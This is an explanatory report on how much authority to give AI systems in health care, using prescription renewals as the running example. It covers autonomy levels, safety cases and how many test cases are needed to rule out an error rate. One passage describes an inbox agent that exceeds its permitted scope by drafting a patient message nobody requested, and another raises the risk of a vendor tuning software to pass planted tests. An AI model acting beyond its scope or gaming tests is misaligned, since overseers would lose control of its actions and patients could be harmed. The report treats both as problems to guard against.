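# Expanding an AI system's authority in health care: the evidence needed, and how failures are detected and contained

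## What it means to give an AI system authority over care

For most of its history in medicine, artificial intelligence (AI) has given advice. Software marks a suspicious spot on a scan or warns of a drug interaction, and a clinician decides what to do. Hospitals, insurers and governments are now beginning to let some systems send prescriptions, answer patients or approve claims themselves. A system's authority is the set of actions it may take without a person approving each one. Someone has to decide how much authority a system gets, on what evidence, and when to take it back.

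### One renewal at five levels

Renewing a prescription is a small task that nearly everyone has needed at some point. Take a woman who has used lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for six years and has four tablets left. In the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed a scale of five levels, A0 to A4. Her renewal would look like this at each of them:

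- A0, informational support: the system explains what the drug does and when she last collected it. She still has to call the clinic, where a physician handles the renewal.
- A1, advisory decision support: the system reads her record and recommends another 90 days at the same dose. The physician writes the prescription, or doesn't.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: the system fills in the prescription, ready to send. Nothing reaches the pharmacy until the physician has looked at her case and approved it.
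- A3, bounded delegated action: the system checks her request against fixed limits (the drug is on a list, the dose is the same, she reports no new symptoms) and sends the prescription itself. Requests outside the limits go to a clinician.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management: the system looks after her blood pressure over months. It raises the dose when her home readings climb, orders a potassium test and revises its plan when the result comes in.

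The scale comes from a viewpoint article, so it rests on argument. Liu and Liu leave it to later studies to test whether two people would assign a system the same level.

### Why the step from A2 to A3 matters most

At A2, an error reaches a patient only if a person misses it. Suppose the system wrongly renews 1 request in 100, and the physician catches 7 of every 10 such mistakes. Then 3 wrong renewals per 1,000 requests reach patients. With the same software at A3, all 10 would. The clinic would also lose the physician's corrections, which were how it learned that the system made mistakes. Unless someone builds another way to detect them, a fault can repeat in every similar case until someone happens to check.

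Other papers also distinguish between advising and acting. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the critical transition at its Level 3, where the system moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the wider field, treats drafting a set of hospital orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously as different degrees of agency. It adds that human oversight is most useful before a high-consequence or irreversible action, and much less useful as a nominal final check.

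Whether a workflow is A2 or A3 on Liu and Liu's definition depends on when a physician reviews each request. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the design of Utah's pilot of automated renewals calls for physicians to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions are sent, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system therefore moves from A2 to A3 at request 251, even though a physician still reviews every request at that stage. A later review can find an error and perhaps undo it, but only after the prescription has been sent.

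A workflow can also be A2 on paper but close to A3 in practice. Liu and Liu require the approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A physician who clears forty renewals with one click doesn't give that kind of approval, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have questioned it, can weaken even a one-by-one review. It makes sense to require the same evidence for such a workflow as for A3.

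Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level on the scale for a given task. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, argues for an agent that prepares packages of low-risk, protocol-driven work for a clinician to review, with deliberate friction at the risky transitions. This approach might save most of the time that delegation would. How much time it still saves after careful review has to be measured, and will differ from task to task.

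### A level belongs to a task-action pair

One product usually does several things, so it has no single level of authority. Doctronic, the company behind the Utah renewals, also runs a free chatbot that gives people health information and a service that connects them with a physician by video. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), covers only renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days' supply of listed drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The state separately authorized another company, Nolla Health, to use AI to issue first prescriptions, including for acne, according to Lund's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

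Liu and Liu therefore assign a level to a task-action pair, meaning one kind of action on one kind of task, such as sending a renewal for a blood pressure drug. They add that a pair has a level only within a particular workflow. For example, two hospitals might use identical software, but one holds a prepared order until a physician signs it, while the other sends it after ten minutes unless somebody objects. The first hospital runs the software at A2 and the second at A3, a difference that the vendor's brochure would not show.

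An AI system can have authority over only part of a task. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes systems that act alone on cases that meet set criteria and only support the clinician on the rest. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney care, likewise sorts an agent's actions by risk. The agent could monitor laboratory values and spot missing tests automatically, while other actions would need a clinician's confirmation or be passed directly to the clinician.

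Permission by the pair also guards against an AI system's authority expanding unnoticed. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an agent with permission to route messages in a clinician's inbox. While doing so, it infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that the clinician never requested. The agent has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Permission to "manage the inbox" would arguably cover what it did, but a scope statement, which lists the permitted actions, patients, data and conditions in writing, would not. Liu and Liu call their version an automation scope of practice and combine it with a safety case, a structured argument that the evidence supports this use in this setting.

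The table gives a clinical and an administrative example for each of the first four levels.

| Level | Clinical example | Administrative example | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | A chatbot explains a diagnosis to a patient | A chatbot explains what an insurance plan covers | Both in everyday use |
| A1 | Software marks a possible bleed on a head scan for the radiologist | Software suggests a billing code to a coder | Both in everyday use |
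| A2 | An agent prepares an order for a physician to sign | An agent drafts a request for an insurer's approval, and staff send it | Both in use |
| A3 | An insulin pump adjusts the dose within set limits; a system renews a prescription | An agent phones patients to confirm appointments | Pumps in everyday use; renewals in a state pilot; calls emerging |

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, gave similar examples in Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained*: an agent might make a call, prepare an order or write a summary for review. The last two are A2 and are much closer to the norm. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study based on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users, found that health care agents work under near-total human oversight for reasons of safety, regulation and liability. *A Futures Framework for Clinical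 AI Governance* also describes current deployments as substantially supervised by people, and places broader delegation in the medium to longer term. A4 belongs in that period too, with the long-standing exception of the insulin pump, which has a narrow task and a sensor that measures the result every few minutes.

A level describes how independently a system acts, not how much harm its errors can cause. Reminder calls and blood thinner renewals are both A3, but a mistaken call wastes a morning, while a mistaken renewal can cause a fatal bleed. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* treats independence and impact as separate axes for this reason. It gives the example of two tools that have the same level of autonomy but differ in impact, one that produces an internal administrative summary and one that explains consent to people joining a trial.

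### Counting the errors

At A3 the system's mistakes go straight to patients, so the person granting authority needs to know which kinds it makes. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 renewal requests, and in 100 of them a renewal would be unsafe, perhaps because the patient has become pregnant or her kidneys have begun to fail. The system should stop those and renew the rest. Invented but plausible results might be:

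| | Unsafe to renew | Safe to renew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System stops the request | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| System renews | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe requests that the system stops, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe requests that it lets through, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The 10 unsafe requests that it renewed are false negatives, and at A3 each one is a prescription sent to a pharmacy. Positive predictive value is the share of stopped requests that were unsafe, here 90 of 585, or about 15%, so a clinician who reviews the stopped requests will find nothing wrong in roughly six out of seven.

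That last number depends heavily on how common the problem is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of all requests that are unsafe. Suppose three clinics use the same software, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Its positive predictive value is 67% in a clinic where prevalence is 10%, 15% where prevalence is 1% (the case in the table), and below 2% where prevalence is 0.1%. When unsafe requests are rare, false alarms from the much larger number of safe requests outnumber the true alarms, and clinicians who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully.

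Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The system in the table is right 95% of the time, while a system that renewed every prescription without checking it would be right 99% of the time but have a sensitivity of zero. Missing data also limits sensitivity, however good the software is, because a system cannot stop a renewal over a blood test result it cannot access. Nonalgorithmic notes that some drugs on Utah's list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, need blood tests for safe use, and cites researchers who found no public evidence that the system can see a patient's results.

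### Who can grant authority

Several bodies can say yes to a system, and each yes covers something different.

A device regulator decides whether a company may market a product for a stated medical use. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in 2018 authorized a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a clinician reading the image. Authorization lets hospitals buy the product, but it doesn't require them to use it or establish that it will work on their patients. For systems built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, the rules are not yet settled. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper for comment, and it drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how consequential an incorrect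 output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a business lobby's response that broadly supports the idea. An Associated Press story, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), reported an FDA spokesperson as saying that the agency had authorized no AI chatbots.

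States license the people who practice medicine, and some now waive their rules for software. Utah gave Doctronic a narrow exemption. Under an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain laws against automated prescription renewals for 12 months, as long as the company follows its protocol. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement or approval. Federal law still applies, injured patients keep their legal remedies, and the state can end the arrangement at any time for any reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services outright. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts think it now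 falls under the FDA's authority.

A hospital decides which AI systems it runs, which records they can read, which orders they can release, and which staff are accountable for them. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organization, has published an eight-step toolkit for this work. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes the steps as running from executive accountability through vendor evaluation to readiness for launch. A hospital can always set stricter rules than the regulator or the state, but it cannot waive a licensing law on its own.

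Insurers control their own payment decisions and can let software make some of them. They can't authorize a system to treat anyone, but their refusal to pay often determines whether a patient is treated, so some states limit how insurers use software. In Texas, SB 815 requires a qualified human reviewer to make any finding that care is not medically necessary, and it lets the state's insurance department audit the algorithms that health plans use, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

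A system may need several of these permissions at once, and a hospital that has them all still knows little about how often the system will be wrong on that hospital's patients.

### Three questions

Whoever authorizes an AI system to take a particular action in a particular task should be able to say how often the system fails at it, how soon someone would notice a failure, and how much harm the failure would do before then.

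The table of renewals shows only how often the system sent an unsafe prescription, which was about 1 in 940. Suppose it sends 200 prescriptions a day. If the clinic notices the problem within a week, one or two unsafe prescriptions will have gone out by then. At the same error rate, if the clinic relies on an audit every 90 days, about 19 will have gone out by the time of the audit.

How much harm those 19 do depends on the drug, how many days' supply each patient received, and whether a pharmacist can still cancel the order. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that machines that touch patients, such as surgical and lifting robots, must be competent, but that their authority should also depend on whether people can detect their failures, interrupt them, reverse or treat the consequences, and limit those consequences. The framework still needs testing, but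 the same reasoning applies to a pharmacy order. A clinic that could not cancel a bad renewal, or would not learn of one for three months, has grounds to keep the system at A2 however well it scores.

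## Setting the acceptable error rate and the number of cases needed

A clinic that wants software to send renewals of blood pressure prescriptions on its own should set acceptable error rates before testing begins. If the clinic waits until it has seen the results, it will be tempted to choose limits that the software narrowly meets. Staff have to write down what the system may do and what could go wrong, find out how often people make errors in the same work today, and decide the highest rate they would tolerate for each kind of error.

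### Writing the scope statement

An error rate means little without a stated set of actions and patients, so the scope statement comes first. For renewals of lisinopril, it might say:

- Action: send a renewal at the current dose, for up to 90 days. The system may not change a dose or start a drug.
- Patients: adults who have taken this dose for at least a year, report no pregnancy and have seen a clinician here in the past 12 months.
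- Data: kidney and potassium results from the past 12 months, a current medication list, and the patient's answers to a fixed set of questions. If anything is missing, the request goes to a clinician.
- Conditions: this version of the software, in this clinic, while a clinician is on duty to take the requests it passes on.
- End: the permission lapses after six months, when the vendor changes the model, or when serious errors exceed the maximum.

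The system must be able to check every limit when a request arrives. It can check a limit such as "patients with a normal kidney result from the past 12 months", but not "patients with healthy kidneys". The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), an advocacy group's model bill for state legislatures, similarly bases a patient's category on the information reasonably available at the time, not on a later diagnosis.

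### Listing the hazards and grading them

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and its risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, take the definition of a hazard from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and give a worked example from an English hospital. The hospital was introducing software from the company Paige that marks suspected cancer on images of prostate tissue. A team of clinicians, machine learning specialists and safety engineers followed the images through the laboratory and asked what would happen if the software's output were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They found eight hazards, of which these are four:

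| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Grades a tumor differently from the pathologist | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Marks healthy tissue along with the tumor | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Delivers its output late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The hospital's own rules created one possible cause of a missed cancer. The hospital wanted patients' identities removed before images reached Paige's software, so a result could be attached to the wrong patient when it came back. The team addressed this with a unique link for each patient. A regulator reviewing only the product could hardly have foreseen this risk.

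Those ratings also depend on the pathologist, who makes every final diagnosis. Jia and colleagues list that diagnosis as a safeguard for seven of the eight hazards. A clinic that moves a task from A2 to A3 therefore can't reuse its old hazard list unchanged. It should remove every safeguard that relies on a person checking the case, then rate the hazards again with the safeguards that remain.

The grading should consider how easily an error can be corrected as well as how severe it is, because a trivial error can be harder to correct than a severe one. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, distinguish between undoing an action and rescuing the patient's care. In their hypothetical example, a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular testing, is traveling when a test is due. An agent postpones the test,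 reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Staff could reverse each step in seconds, but if closing the task removed the only reminder, nobody may know that there is anything to reverse. Liu and Liu suggest asking whether the patient's body still allows a correction, whether staff could reach the patient and act in time, and whether the records would reveal the problem. Nobody has yet tested the framework on patients, but a clinic can easily ask these questions about each hazard on its list.

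Some hazards should rule out delegating a task to an AI system. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes four tiers of delegation. The most restrictive is for physician-led work where, for example, the harm may be irreversible or the output is hard to verify.

### Measuring the comparator

The benchmark is how well the same work is done today, including errors and delays. For prescription renewals, the clinic could draw a random sample of last year's requests and have experts look for unsafe renewals, needless refusals and patients who ran out of tablets while waiting. The same experts should later judge the system's decisions by the same definitions, without knowing which decisions came from the system. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, uses its current workflow as the benchmark for AI tools, according to the newsletter The Bandwidth. Its chief health information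 officer has said that clinicians sometimes make documentation errors at rates comparable to the tools'.

Without a measured comparator, people tend to hold software to a standard that they don't meet themselves. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 poll of the radiology department at a Copenhagen hospital. An algorithm for grading knee arthritis had misread its first patient there, which prompted the poll. On average, the 44 staff members in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of readings by people but only 6.8% of readings by AI. In an earlier study, human readers had disagreed with experts on 10–14% of such images, and the algorithm had disagreed with them on 13%. The poll was informal and covered only one department, but a manager who applied its 6.8% limit would have rejected an algorithm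 that performed about as well as the human readers.

Comparing an AI program's error rate with physicians' measured rate can still mislead. At CS Connect, a virtual clinic, an AI program questions patients before their video visit and suggests diagnoses and treatments, according to its developer, K Health (2025). An expert panel rated 2.8% of the program's recommendations as potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', according to proLékaře.cz's *Does AI evaluate patients' health more accurately than doctors?*. However, the program withheld advice in about one case in five, when its confidence was low. The physicians could also see its suggestions, so their results don't show how they would have done without it. The figures might support a permission limited to cases where the program is confident, but they provide little evidence about other cases.

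### The dispute over the bar

People who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about what the system has to beat.

One option is to require an AI system to perform as well as the average clinician. In *JAMA* in April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a federal license for autonomous clinical AI. As Bergman explained to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a system would have to score at or above the median of recent test-takers on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, then work under supervision as a resident does. The best reason for this standard is consistency, since society already lets people who perform at about this level treat patients, and rejecting software that does as well makes nobody safer. Its weakness is that the exam tests medical knowledge rather than the ability to complete tasks. Liu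 and Liu cite one study in which an AI system's management plans for simulated patients were no worse than those of primary care physicians, and a separate benchmark in which the best agent completed only 46% of long tasks in electronic health records.

Many patients and physicians want more than parity. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* describes a 2025 survey of 1,000 people in Sweden, half of them physicians, in which both groups wanted AI to be more accurate than people. For serious situations such as chest pain, many members of the public wanted no missed cases at all. Fewer than half of each group responded. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed said that the software's error rate must match that of the best dermatologist. Preferences alone are a weak argument for a stricter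 standard. A stronger argument is that software repeats its mistakes. A physician who misreads potassium results endangers that physician's patients, while a faulty update can endanger patients in every clinic that installs it, on the same day. Software and physicians with the same average error rate can therefore have very different worst cases. Liu and Liu warn that incident reports may miss defects shared across clinics.

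Requiring zero missed cases goes too far, though. Rasmus Arvidsson, one of the Swedish researchers, pointed out that an AI that declares everyone sick will never miss a disease. Any standard must therefore also limit false alarms.

The lowest bar is the care patients would otherwise get, which may be none. The Cicero Institute argues that shortages and waiting times are harms happening now, so delaying the introduction of AI is a choice to let them continue. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), the paper behind the Swedish survey, notes that even modest accuracy can be valuable if it widens access to care. For a patient with no physician within reach, a system somewhat worse than a physician may still be far better than nothing. But places without physicians also have the fewest people to notice and correct an error. Liu and Liu accept that restricting AI can cause harm where no clinician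 is available, but they don't think scarcity justifies unrestricted autonomy.

The clinic can resolve much of this dispute by specifying which patients it means. If a physician would have renewed the prescription the next day, the AI system should be compared with that physician. If the patient would have gone three weeks without tablets, the system should be compared with three weeks of untreated high blood pressure, provided that someone has measured the wait. The clinic shouldn't apply the second patient's lower standard to the first. The danger of a repeated fault is a good reason to require the system to do better than the average clinician on errors that cause permanent harm. For minor errors, matching the average clinician seems enough.

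### A maximum rate for each grade

The clinic can now attach a number to each grade of error. These are invented, as shares of all requests:

| Grade of error | Example | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and hard to reverse | Renews lisinopril, which can injure a fetus, for a patient who has reported a pregnancy | 1 in 10,000 |
| All serious errors together | The above, or renews despite a dangerously high potassium result | 0.5% |
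| Minor | Sends 30 days' supply in place of 90 | 2% |
| Needless referral | Passes a safe request to a clinician | 10% |

Turning the rates into counts makes them easier to judge. At 200 renewals a day, even a maximum of 0.5% permits one serious error every day. The clinic may want a lower figure once it sees that.

Published thresholds offer little help. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* suggests an accuracy of roughly 60–70% for drafts that a clinician always reviews and 75–85% for software that finds evidence for a clinician, but it calls these figures illustrative and leaves each institution to set its own. *Paper to Pixels* cites a framework that bases the minimum threshold on how critical the task is, how well people do it, and what margin of error clinical practice accepts. The hazard list and the comparator provide most of this information.

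### Joining the pieces in a safety case

A safety case connects these decisions to the test results that follow. It has a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For the renewals, one branch might be:

- Claim: within its scope statement, the system makes serious errors in fewer than 0.5% of requests.
- Argument: the test requests resemble the clinic's own, independent experts judged every one, and the statistical upper limit on the error rate is below 0.5%.
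- Evidence: the experts' findings, the counts, and a record of how the clinic chose the requests.

Someone who doubts the claim can now challenge a particular link. They might object, for example, that the test ran in August, when few older patients made requests. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 paper on accountability, quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that writing the case down exposes assumptions people had made without noticing. Other branches of the case would cover the remaining hazards, the supervision and the fallback. In the terms of *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the claim above is constrained, because it holds only under stated conditions, and its evidence could include field data such as logs as well as tests.

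Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, they usually have to show that someone has understood and dealt with all the relevant risks, whereas a compliance approach presumes a product is safe if it meets certain technical standards.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has built them into its rules. The DCB0129 standard covers manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 covers the organizations that use it. NHS England explains that a hospital can ask the manufacturer for its safety case report but remains responsible for its own assessment under DCB0160. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current versions, from 2018, don't adequately address the risks of AI. Khozam (2025), a lead pharmacist at a London hospital trust,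 wrote in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* that the standards suit predictable software with fixed logic and assume that testing reveals every risk. A consultation on revising them closed in September 2026. Many hospitals don't follow even the existing versions. BMJ Group (2026) reported on research that found NHS organizations "systematically failing to comply."

### How many clean cases rule out a given error rate

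Suppose the system handles n requests and experts find no serious error. The true rate could still be above zero, because a system that fails once in 1,000 requests will often get through 100 without a failure. To find out how high the rate could plausibly be, call it p. The chance that one request goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent requests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

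(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The upper limit is 1% after 300 error-free cases and 0.5% after 600. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free cases, or 150 days of work for a system that handles 200 requests a day. If all 250 requests in the first phase of Utah's renewal pilot were error-free, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

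"Clean" has to mean that an expert looked for errors and found none. A high agreement rate among busy reviewers doesn't establish that.

### When the system makes some errors

Most systems will make a few errors during a test. The 3 in the formula then rises to 4.7 after one error, 7.8 after three and 19.4 after twelve.

A system whose true rate of serious errors is 0.3% meets the clinic's bar of 0.5%, but it can still fail a test that is too small. In 1,000 cases it would make about 3 serious errors. The upper limit is then 7.8 ÷ 1,000, or 0.78%, so the system fails. In 4,000 cases it would make about 12, the upper limit is 19.4 ÷ 4,000, or 0.49%, and it passes. The observed rate is 0.3% in both tests, but the smaller one can't rule out a much higher true rate.

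Even with 4,000 cases, the result depends heavily on chance, because a thirteenth error would have pushed the upper limit above 0.5%. The table gives the odds for this system.

| Cases tested | Most serious errors allowed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.3% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20% |
| 4,000 | 12 | 58% |
| 6,600 | 23 | 80% |
| 9,000 | 33 | 89% |

In every row, a system whose true error rate is 0.5% or worse has less than a 5% chance of passing. A larger test mainly reduces the chance of rejecting a good system, so a vendor confident in its product should want one. A system needs far more cases if its true error rate is only slightly below 0.5% than if it is well below.

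### Comparing the system directly with clinicians

A fixed maximum error rate of 0.5% works if the clinic trusts its measurement of the clinicians' error rate. Otherwise, it can test the system and the clinicians side by side and check whether the system's error rate is higher by more than a small amount, called the non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the system passes if the upper confidence limit on the difference (its error rate minus the clinicians') is below 0.2 points.

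Such a comparison can require many cases. If both the system and the clinicians make serious errors in 0.5% of cases, the test needs about 15,400 cases in each group for an 80% chance of passing. If the system's true rate is instead 0.3%, about 3,100 in each group are enough, because its real advantage adds to the margin.

The clinic should choose the margin before the test, by asking how many extra errors the benefits would justify. A margin of 0.2 points permits 2 more serious errors per 1,000 patients, which quicker renewals may or may not justify. Careless review makes the test easier to pass, because the two groups look more alike when experts overlook errors in both. If each new version only has to come within 0.2 points of the version before it, five versions could raise the error rate by a full percentage point without any of them failing. The clinic should therefore compare every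 version with the original clinicians' results or with a fresh measurement of them.

### Looking at the results early

Checking results as cases accumulate can spare a clinic from waiting for 9,000 cases when the answer is clear after 2,000, but stopping at the first pass gives a bad system several chances to pass by luck. Suppose a system's true error rate is 0.5%, so it should fail. A single check after 4,000 cases would pass it about 4% of the time. If the clinic checks after every 1,000 cases and stops as soon as the upper limit falls below 0.5%, the chance of wrongly passing the system by the fourth check is about 9%.

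Sequential tests allow for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one during the Second World War that lets evaluators check the results after every case. In one example, a system should pass if its true rate of serious errors is 0.3% and fail if it is 0.5%. The system gains 1 point for each case without a serious error and loses 254 for each serious error. It passes if its score reaches 1,440 and fails if its score falls to −1,120. With these limits, a system with a true rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 0.3% has about a 10% chance of failing.

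A system that makes no errors needs 1,440 cases under this scheme, compared with 600 under the rule of three, because the results can be checked at any time. The higher minimum is usually worthwhile. Testing a system with a true error rate of 0.3% takes about 5,000 cases on average, though it can take many more, compared with 9,000 for a fixed test with similar chances of a wrong decision. Control charts apply related reasoning once the system is in use.

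### Clusters and subgroups

All of these counts assume that the cases are independent, and cases from one clinic or one clinician rarely are. They share habits of record-keeping, local software settings and similar patients, so if the system stumbles over one of them it will probably stumble over others. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike the cases within a cluster are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases.

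Suppose the 4,000 test cases came from 40 clinicians with 100 patients each, and ρ is just 0.01. The design effect is 1.99, so the cases are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. The 12 errors then count as 6, the upper limit rises to 0.59%, and the system no longer passes. If the cases came from four hospitals with 1,000 patients each and the same ρ, they would be equivalent to only about 360 independent cases. Adding patients from new hospitals therefore increases the effective sample size more than adding the same number from existing ones.

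The system can also pass overall and still be dangerous for one group of patients. If 5% of the 4,000 patients have kidney disease, that group has 200 patients. Even if the system makes no serious errors in the group, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its serious error rate at 1.5%, three times the bar. Meeting the bar would take 600 patients with kidney disease and no serious errors among them, and the clinic would need to test 12,000 patients to reach that number by ordinary sampling. It can seek out extra patients with kidney disease for the test, or leave the group out of the scope statement until it has enough. It should do the same for every group in which the system could plausibly behave differently, such as patients who don't speak English. It should name these groups in advance, because someone who searches dozens of groups afterwards will find some that look bad, or good,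 by chance.

### When the harm is too rare to count

If a harm should happen less than once in 100,000 renewals, the rule of three requires 300,000 renewals without that harm to show that the system meets the limit. At 200 renewals a day, that takes more than four years, and the vendor will have replaced the software long before then.

One way around this is to count precursor errors, the more common mistakes that come before the harm. Lisinopril can raise potassium, and high potassium can stop the heart. Few patients will die this way, but the clinic can count how often the system renews lisinopril despite a high potassium result. If that happens in 20 of 10,000 requests, and 1 in 50 of those patients would come to severe harm, the expected rate of severe harm is 4 in 100,000. The estimate depends on the 1 in 50, which has to come from earlier patients' outcomes. If the system's mistakes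 affect sicker patients than the clinicians' mistakes did, the true rate will be higher.

Planted test cases are more efficient still. Staff write requests they know are unsafe, such as one from a patient who mentions a pregnancy only in a free-text comment, and mix them in with ordinary requests. They also block any planted prescription from reaching a pharmacy. If the system stops all 300 planted requests, the rule of three puts the share it misses below 1%. If 1% of real requests are unsafe, then fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all requests should lead to an unsafe renewal. Reaching that limit with ordinary requests would have taken 30,000 of them. However, the planted requests must be as hard to recognize as real unsafe ones, and people can only plant dangers they have thought of. The clinic should also keep the planted requests from the vendor, who might tune the software to pass.

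Both methods require assumptions that a plain count does not, so the action should be easy to reverse. The clinic could hold each prescription for a few hours before the pharmacy receives it, or start with a 30-day supply. If the harm would be permanent and the action cannot be delayed, the task should stay at A2.

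## Tests and trials before the system works alone

The clinic's 4,000 test cases could come from an exam, last year's records, another hospital or patients waiting for an answer today. Cheap tests usually come first, since they can rule out a bad system before it is used on patients. But the less a test resembles the clinic's own live work, the less a good result supports letting the system act alone.

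### Exam questions and simulated patients

An exam-style benchmark tests a system on written questions or invented patients and scores its answers against experts' criteria. Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI reports that its models' performance on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and the later o3. The company also describes a gap between what models can do and how people use them.

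One likely reason for the gap is that a benchmark usually supplies the facts of the case, while a real patient may not mention the important one. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed new research on chatbots and triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. He concluded that clinicians were still better at real triage because they routinely work from incomplete information. Published studies tend to test models that companies have since replaced, so his conclusion may not hold for the newest ones.

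A clinic can reject a system that scores badly on a benchmark, but a high score doesn't show that the system can find a potassium result in that clinic's records or notice that one is missing.

### Past records

A retrospective test runs the system on old cases whose outcomes are already known. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on 115,973 screening exams from 2015 and 2016 at five NHS services. They counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months of the exam. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first of the two people who had read each exam. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the first reader, which was within the margin of 5 percentage points that the researchers had set in advance.

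Both sensitivities look low because the count includes cancers found up to three years after screening. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers found at the screening itself, the same system's sensitivity was 91.3%. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure for the system, so a buyer needs to ask which cancers count as missed.

Records also leave out some of the mistakes people made. If a physician renewed lisinopril without checking the patient's potassium, the record shows an ordinary renewal. A system that makes the same mistake will appear to follow good practice unless experts judge the request without relying on the physician's decision.

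Old data may also differ from current data. Most of the exams in the Google test came from an older model of mammography machine. On the small number from a newer model by the same manufacturer, the system would have recalled 10.9% of women for further tests, compared with 6.3% on the older model.

### A developer's figures at a new hospital

External validation means testing a system at a site that played no part in building it. The best-known example involves a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

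Researchers usually summarize such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

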